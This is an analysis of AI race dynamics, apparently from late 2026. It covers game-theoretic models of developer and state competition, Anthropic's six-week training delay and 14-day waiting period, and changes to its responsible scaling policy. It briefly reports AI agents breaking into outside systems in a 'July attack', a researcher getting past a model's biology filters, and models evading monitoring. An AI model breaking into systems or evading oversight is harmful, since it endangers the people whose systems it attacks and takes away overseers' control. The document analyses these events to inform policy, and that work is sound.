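A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the hazard is 0.9. The firms start level, exactly at the edge of what is safe:

- If both race, profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1, with a hazard of 0.9.
- If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, with no hazard.

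Racing adds 0.5 to growth and 0.9 to the hazard, so both firms do better by pacing. In general, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when:

- effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The danger may grow as a race goes on. The effective hazard converts it into the constant rate that would make racing equally costly.

None of this means that either firm will slow down first. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety, it removes the danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − g) × α = 1 in its own profits. That is more than the hazard of 0.9 it avoids, so against a rival that will always race, it should race too. The thresholds of 0.5 and 1 create three regions:

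| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that always races |

In the middle region, a leader has to guess how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead. For each unit of the leader's current profit, racing at once is worth 0.345, while slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing. Their formulas imply that slowing is worth 0.370 if the rival slows down too. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will do the same.

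Larger leads make restraint less attractive, because the leader has more to lose and has to wait longer for the rival to catch up. With twice the lead, the leader needs a 48% chance that the rival will join it in slowing down. With three times the lead, slowing down would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to join. This is a problem for Scott Alexander's fallback plan, because a developer with a large lead would use it for safety only if it cared about more than profit.

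A safety warning can make pacing easier or harder for the two firms to sustain. If it shows that racing is more dangerous than they thought, they have more reason to keep pacing. But if it shows that capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, the firms would have to wait longer and give up more while safety catches up, and if the gap is large enough, both prefer to keep racing.

### What rivals can see

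In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but real developers keep their newest models internal for a time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag before a new model is deployed and rivals can see it. A firm that cheats on mutual pacing can race throughout the lag, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead of (1 − g) × the lag. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, mutual pacing can last if the lag is no more than about 0.6 units of time. If the lag is longer, a firm does better by cheating. If the effective hazard is above the upper threshold, pacing can last however long the lag is.

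Evaluators with access to internal models would shorten the lag and could reassure rivals that a developer really was holding back. However, this version of the model assumes that an AI system creates no danger until the firm deploys it, which fits the July attack badly. If hidden systems are dangerous too, racing in secret is worse for the firm doing it than the calculation assumes.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can stop advancing but never restart. Danger comes only from advancing, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a level of capability at which one firm's stop leads the other to stop too. One firm can therefore end the race by stopping, but this happens late. In one example, a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms can go on to 3.5,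 where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until catastrophe is certain. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every possible outcome is also a race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

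Company leaders face the same problem. As Fudenberg and Koh report, Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

### A prize for coming first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the race in months and probabilities. In this analysis, three developers start with a model that automates machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

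The three developers go faster than they would if they chose their pace together, for two reasons. First, they compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own.

Gan expresses these incentives as the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together:

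- Under a common rule: 0.25%, the monthly rate at which developers discount later profits.
- Acting separately, with no reward for speed: 3 × 0.25 = 0.75%.
- Racing for the prize: 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25%.

A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that removes less than 33 times as much danger as the group would require to accept it. The results below include two arrival times, 16 and 20 months, calculated from Gan's formula.

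| What the developers do | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All race, but must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One almost stops, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All follow a common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
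| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The best rule for all three developers to share is close to a halt on research. Capabilities would still advance, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and even a tiny share of it eventually becomes substantial. For the same reason, a moderate cut achieves little. If all three developers halved the share of computing power they use for research, from 50% to 25%, they would finish only four months later.

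When the safety quota makes developers spend more on safety, they move the rest of their computing power from customers to research. They finish sooner than before, which cancels part of the quota's benefit.

### When one developer slows alone

If one developer cuts its research to 0.06% while its rivals are free to choose their own level, they reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each rival already expects to win about half the time and has slightly less to gain from speed. The one developer's large sacrifice delays its rivals by only about two months.

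Yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. In this model each developer's systems contribute a third of the danger, so the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed down at all. Their response accounts for only about four percentage points of the drop.

This reduction of 18 percentage points is large for one company to make alone, though Gan stresses that it is just 27% of what the common rule achieves. Less drastic restraint has a smaller effect. A developer that cuts its research to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

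A voluntary pledge by all three developers would not last in the model either, because each would gain by speeding up again once all had slowed to the shared pace.

### The Accord in the model

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each developer free to choose how much research to do. The reward for speed and the 8.25% threshold stay the same.

The Accord's audits might still lower the danger by improving safety work. If they led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, which the Accord doesn't require, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one developer almost stopped. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall from 75% to 63% at the developers' old speed, but they would speed up, raising it to 66%.

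This conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions. The model has no boards and fixes each developer's research share for the whole period, so an auditor's report cannot persuade a board to halt a training run. In reality, the Accord could slow a developer in that way, although it does not require boards to act. Gan also does not try to measure how well the audits work.

According to Gan, ideal open source would slow the race. If all three developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the pace of the common rule. But real releases come late, leave out private research and help foreign rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but they studied a different kind of information. Their teams learn how close their rivals are, which encourages recklessness, while Gan's developers receive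 their rivals' discoveries, which makes winning impossible.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the model doesn't predict an 18-month race. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so.

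How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on similar choices. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it when developers already take full account of the danger their own research adds closes only 39%. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The result depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. If it counts for half as much, racing developers spend 8% on research, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it counts for twice as much, they put everything except the safety share into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. The ranking of the policies is more reliable than any of the percentages.

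### States that would rather halt

Governments face a similar choice, and some researchers argue that a joint halt could be in each government's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually have in mind. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone scores 4, and one that holds back alone scores 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

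Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these scores understate the dangers of a race and overstate what the winner gains, since a rival that fell behind could steal models or sabotage data centres. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 and for a joint race to 1. Under the revised scores, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, but it should still race against one that races. The scores only rank the outcomes, so they don't measure how strong either incentive is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, because racing helps convince the other side that it must race too.

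Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a halt makes sense. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Let C be the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these thresholds:

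- C above 1.6: each country prefers to halt if the other does.
- C above 8.9: each prefers to halt even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Between the two thresholds, both countries would like a joint halt but need to trust each other. In a more unequal contest, the leader may want to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake.

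For a government, human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. A government that accepted the 15% figure should therefore halt alone, and no government has done so. Roussel and colleagues reply that governments act on the danger they perceive, and that their concern is growing. The official steps they cite, such as new AI safety institutes, mostly date from 2023 and 2024, before the US government shifted its attention to competitiveness. Co-author Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for a halt.

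A joint halt also needs monitoring, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) accounts for its cost. Countries can sustain a halt only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the halt, so each month a cheat could advance faster and the other side would have less time to respond. In an illustrative case, the agreement can last about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much.

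Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion about danger. One might expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan argues that it cannot if everyone suffers equally whoever causes it. A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance of ruin and D its cost, and suppose the loser gets nothing:

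- Deploying first: (1 − p) × V − p × D.
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −p × D.

The cost of ruin appears in both lines and cancels out, so a worse disaster does not discourage either side. Tan concludes that smaller disasters will not stop the race either, because the winner still gets the full prize.

The size of the disaster, D, cancels out only if the chance of ruin is the same whether a country waits or not. If V = 1 and waiting cuts that chance from 10% to 5%, waiting is better once D is above 18. Restraint does reduce the chance of ruin in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which explains most of their disagreement with Tan. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize so that the runner-up loses less.

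### Szilard's request to Joliot

Physicists tried a form of unilateral restraint in 1939. German chemists had recently split the uranium atom by hitting it with particles called neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, which could make a bomb possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and suggested that physicists keep such results out of print, especially because of Nazi Germany.

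In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group found the neutrons and asked a journal to hold their papers. Joliot's group also found them and published in *Nature* that month. Szilard's allies then cabled to propose that everyone delay publication. Joliot's group replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported on related work. The Americans answered that this work revealed nothing important, but Joliot still chose to publish. The Americans released their own papers, and in April Joliot's group reported how many neutrons each split produced. Within days, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

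The Americans' restraint lasted only weeks, and one refusal was enough to end it. Joliot had mistaken a harmless news report for a sign that the other side was already publishing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow or unclear information is so damaging because it leads to this kind of mistake. However, the Americans were holding back publication, not research. A single article gives a discovery to everyone, so one holdout who publishes does more damage than a developer that races ahead but keeps its methods private.

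In 1940 American scientists set up a committee to screen sensitive papers for the main journals, and Fermi and Szilard's measurements of graphite stayed secret. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out for their reactors, which delayed their programme. This collective arrangement worked better than an earlier personal appeal, but by then the war had begun, and the Americans used secrecy to help win the race.

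### What would settle the disagreement

The most important difference between the models is whose AI creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm matters, so a developer that stops while an equal rival continues removes no danger. In Gan's model, every developer adds to the danger. This year's incidents offer some support for Gan's model, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, but by far the largest attack came mainly from one internal model. Evaluators could run the same tests on several developers' internal AI models to estimate how much less dangerous the weaker ones are. If the weaker ones are nearly as dangerous, a developer can reduce the total danger by stopping even if nobody follows.

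Researchers also need to know how much a developer loses by arriving late. Gan infers this from an assumed racing speed, but companies could look for it in their sales records from the delayed launches of Mythos and Astra. If customers left for a competitor during those delays and later returned, the loss from arriving late is smaller than executives fear, and rivals have less reason to take advantage of a pause.

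How fast news spreads is easier to measure. Embedded evaluators could record when a developer first has a new capability and when its rivals find out. A gap of a few days would favour mutual restraint, while one of many months would make secret racing much more tempting.

The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China because rivals learn from the leader. None of the models of competing companies fully captures this learning, but Gan's model of two countries includes it. In that model, the country behind closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month by picking up the leader's methods, which at first provides 81% of its progress.

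However, Gan derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up, and nobody has measured it. Researchers could test it by comparing how quickly rivals improve after a leader releases a model with how quickly they improve while the leader keeps one private. A large difference would mean that a leader can slow the field by holding back, at least until the others catch up.

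## How much time a delay buys and what the time is worth

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back in several ways, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The measures came with dates and durations, so forecasters could now estimate the effect of a leading developer's restraint. Their estimates range from two days to about five weeks, depending on the measure and on what it is supposed to delay. People who accept the same estimate still disagree about whether the extra time is worth having.

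### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes several other measures:

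- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve.
- It has limited its own use of one frontier model until it has done more testing.
- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.
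- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones.

Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will wait longer.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is weak evidence about how much the delay set Anthropic back, since the essay covered much else, but it suggests that shareholders don't expect the company to lose its place.

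A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic was giving anything up, or had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. The staff moves are harder to dismiss this way, because Anthropic loses those people's work on capabilities regardless of its training schedule.

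### Why six weeks may gain only three days

The AI Futures Project put the training delay into its model of how AI research speeds up. Lifland reports that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if it stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

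| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | not given |

Unlike the training delay, which happens once, a waiting period applies to each new model, so it delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

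A developer can also make up part of a delay by the time a training run finishes. Suppose its computing power doubles every six months. A run that starts six weeks late then has about 17% more computing power, so if it would have taken 90 days, it takes 77 and finishes 29 days late instead of 42. During the delay, researchers also improve the methods the run will use, and they can train existing models further. Amodei and Lifland may therefore both be right, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company with a product to sell while hardly changing the date when AI becomes dangerous.

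Similarly, waiting periods lose much of their effect because research continues with the best model already in use. If a new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one achieves what the new one would in 50, so a 60-day wait delays research by ten days. If the new model would double the speed, the delay is 30 days. Häggström arrived at 84 days for six 14-day waits by assuming no progress during any of them. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that.

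Even these figures may be too high. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies only to Anthropic. If a rival is two weeks behind and doesn't wait, Anthropic can delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by at most two weeks, however long it holds back. If the rival is already ahead, Anthropic's wait delays the first arrival only to the extent that the rival had been learning from Anthropic.

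This makes the scope of a pause at least as important as its length. In Irving's plan, the company could stop only its frontier training runs, or stop small-scale capability research as well. Stopping both would gain far more time per week of pause, because small-scale research lets a developer catch up with its original schedule.

### Whether large training runs set the pace

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason in December to expect little from delaying one large run. He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. If most progress comes from better methods, a company that postpones a big run but keeps looking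 for them loses only part of its speed.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

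The trouble is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples, scored on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise capability considerably without new pretraining. A limit on loss might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Developers could also alter the measured loss by changing how they train or test their models.

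Pretraining still adds some capability, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Delaying a training run can therefore delay capabilities, but how much depends on how the developer uses the chips in the meantime. If it uses them for reinforcement learning or to test new algorithms, its progress may slow very little.

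### What a waiting period should block

A developer can wait before releasing a model, before using it internally or before training the next one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers a wait before internal use. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

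Blocking the next training run as well would create an overhang, annawang warns. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they could not train, so the next model could be a much bigger jump. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Under Anthropic's version, safety researchers can use a new model for two weeks while capability researchers must keep using the old one. Giving safety researchers access first is sensible, but two weeks is a short time to find the most important problems. annawang expects faults to emerge slowly in agent swarms and long tasks, as they did in the swarm at OpenAI.

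The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would count the delay only from the day the developer releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel thinks using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it. A company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model should therefore not use it to build the next one.

Anthropic has paused general releases because its misuse filters aren't good enough, but its waiting rule would still let an unreleased model work on its successor from the fifteenth day. Patel's rule would prevent that, but public release gives criminals access to the model and lets rivals learn from its answers. The rule would also give a company in a hurry a new reason to release too early.

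### How long a leader can stop

How long a developer can delay without losing its lead depends on its closest rivals. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, slightly longer than the AI Futures Project's summer estimate of 4 to 8 months. Gan's paper on agreements between rival countries shows how such a lead shrinks when the leader stops. The country behind copies the leader's methods and does its own research, which speeds up as its computing power and models improve.

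In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely. By Gan's equation, the follower closes about a sixth of the gap in the first six weeks and about 60% in six months. The rest takes another six months because there is less and less left to copy. A leader that halts for more than a year loses first place, and one that restarts sooner keeps only part of its lead.

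Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so the paper is more useful for showing what changes the catch-up time. Growing computing power shortens it. Suppose both countries halt, and the country that is behind later restarts in secret. The gap between them is the same as on the first day, but both have kept installing chips. In the paper's example, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research at a given level of capability doubles in speed every year. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to about 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

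Secrecy lengthens the time the country behind needs to catch up. By the same equation, it would need about 20 months instead of 12 if it could copy nothing. Theft of the leader's weights would close the gap almost at once. The security work Anthropic is doing during its delay could therefore preserve more time than the delay provides.

American developers can delay for less time before another American developer catches up, because their computing power is more alike. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months and a three-month gap in about two and a half. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were both shorter than that, but if one company halted completely for six months, a rival would probably catch up.

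### What the time is worth

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, but that an extra year or two now would help greatly. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would not gain that much time, whether or not it would be enough. Lifland wants many years, and thinks one or two would not be enough even if AI speeds up the safety research.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause of no set length, lasting until alignment and security are much better. On that timetable, a 126-day delay would add at least a third to the time left, but if Lifland is right, the problem would still be unsolved when the delay ended.

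Gan's model helps show how far these views conflict. It assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger from every later model by 64%. The table applies that rate to extra time before AI takes over AI research, using the two starting levels of risk Gan considers. The table leaves out rivals and any danger during the delay.

| Extra time for safety research | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75% | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 25% |
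|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 74.7% | 24.8% |
| 37 days | 71% | 23% |
| 126 days | 62% | 18% |
| 1 year | 39% | 10% |
| 2 years | 16% | 4% |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 0.2% |

At this rate, Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland is right that making a high risk very small takes much longer. Some of their disagreement is therefore about how much remaining risk is acceptable and how high the risk was at the start. A delay of 126 days is well worth having in both columns, while the three days gained by delaying one training run make almost no difference.

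But Gan chose the 64%, which nobody has measured, so that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, two figures taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If safety research goes half as fast as this assumes, every delay in the table must be twice as long to achieve the same reduction.

Assuming a steady rate also leaves out Amodei's main claim. If safety research were equally productive every year, a year's pause in 2023 would have lowered today's danger as much as a year's pause now. He must think safety research has become far more productive as models have improved, and what researchers learned from the July attack is some evidence that it has. But the same argument could be used to put off a pause forever. In 2028, someone could say the models of 2026 were too simple to be worth stopping for. Amodei's case for pausing now holds only if today's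 models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over.

More effort can also substitute for more time. In Gan's model, a developer that doubles the share of computing power it spends on safety learns about 21% faster. Over an 18-month race, that adds the equivalent of nearly four months of ordinary safety research. The model includes computing power but not staff, so it can't estimate the effect of moving more than 100 employees. If the move has an effect close to that size, it will do more for safety than the six-week delay.

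### The danger of holding a model and of building the next

Time spent waiting is not necessarily safe. Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, and it builds up with every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways its developers have never seen, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

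- monthly hazard = (danger of holding + danger of building × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

When a developer halts, the second danger disappears, but the first remains and falls only as safety research advances. In Gan's main example, the two dangers contribute equally to the total danger over a full-speed race.

At Gan's rate of learning, a one-month pause removes about 8% of the remaining danger but means keeping the current model for another month. If the remaining danger totals 60%, the pause removes about 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile as long as keeping the current model for that month carries a danger of less than 5%. Today's models almost certainly fall below that threshold. A model capable of taking over might not, which is a strong reason to pause before building one.

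Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model, and its limits on release and internal use make its existing models safer to keep. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI had already trained, so delaying the next one would not have prevented it.

The timing of a delay also matters. In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race. A rule that allows only older models to do AI research slows the leader most in those months. Gan finds that if another country keeps racing, such a rule lowers the leader's risk but raises the world's, because the other country catches up when capabilities are already high and two countries are then running dangerous models instead of one. Rules that reserve computing power for other uses spread the delay over the whole race. The risk from another country catching up is a serious problem for a long waiting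 period in the United States alone, but matters less for a 14-day one.

### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Anthropic's 14-day experiment could show how much a waiting period delays research. While the new model is available only for safety work, embedded evaluators could give similar research tasks to one team using it and another using the old model. If the new model makes people 20% faster, the wait sets Anthropic back a little over two days, or seven days if the model doubles their speed.

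Whether the training delay slows AI development depends on how the computing power is used instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. If Anthropic's chips moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning in December, the sceptical commenter was largely right. A fall in the total computing power used to improve capabilities would be evidence against the commenter's view.

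Published figures may not be enough to determine how fast capabilities are growing. When METR studied the acceleration at Anthropic, much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Kaplan wants developers to track several measures together, including how well models can evade monitoring. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

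The value of the time is harder to measure, but researchers could get evidence by taking safety methods that work on a current Claude model, applying them unchanged to its successor and counting how many still work. If most do, safety knowledge accumulates roughly as Gan assumes, and even a few months now would make later models safer. If most fail, a year of work on today's models would achieve much less than Amodei hopes. Much of the work would then have to wait for more dangerous models, and developers would have to hold those models while they did it.

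## Whether promises to stop have held

Anthropic delayed its next training run because Amodei judged in November that it should. In his essay, he classes such measures as "voluntary actions".

A chief executive under more pressure might decide differently. Many people have therefore wanted developers to promise well in advance that they will stop if their models become too dangerous. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

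### How an if-then commitment works

A developer might promise to have filters on dangerous questions and protection against theft ready before its model can help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. If these safeguards weren't ready in time, the developer would stop training or withhold the model. The developer also needs tests to find out whether a model can give that help.

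People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a rule, because it is a fairly small burden until a model approaches the threshold. But its supporters wanted different things from it. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented responsible scaling policies, or RSPs, as the concrete proposal that campaigners for a pause lacked. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary action by companies "isn't enough", and hoped the policies would make regulation easier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, wanted RSPs to push companies into building safeguards faster. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of the new policy, he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

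### Anthropic's pause clause

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 meant stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes the policy's central commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level concerned.

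Before Anthropic first had to move up a level, it revised the policy three times, as Anthropic records in the policy's changelog:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests.
- In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one.
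- On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards eight days after the last change. The second and third revisions removed requirements shortly before Anthropic would have had to meet them, although none of the revisions was unreasonable by itself.

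The safeguards were still a success for the policy. Anthropic applied the stricter level when it could no longer show that the danger from its new model was low, even though it had no proof that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) without the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters do more than slightly inconvenience a serious attacker. A researcher who later got past the biology filters said it took around 40 hours of work and that the flaw had since been fixed.

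The next levels were much harder. Karnofsky expected them to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both that threshold and the pause clause, just as a pause was becoming a realistic prospect. Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy since February 2025, so the test result did not start the effort to change it.

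### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. That version makes a few unconditional promises, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it broke even those. An appendix contains the three promises about competitors described earlier. Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models as needed for safety when it has a clear lead, to do the same when every competitor has strong safeguards, and to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

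The new promises reverse the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show its safeguards were adequate. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack.

In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This creates no new obligation, since a company is always free to pause, but it stops anyone at Anthropic from arguing that the policy rules out a pause in cases it doesn't mention.

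The first two promises also depend on what counts as highly capable. One way to qualify is to speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined in April as doubling its speed compared with progress without AI's help. Anthropic narrowed this test in July. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed but AI tools kept it steady, that would arguably have counted under the April wording. It no longer counts, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration.

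METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, which is close to this line. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks and is very uncertain, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the line. Even if it had, the company probably wouldn't be obliged to delay. OpenAI is too close behind for the first promise to apply, and the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to find strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk.

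### What other developers have promised

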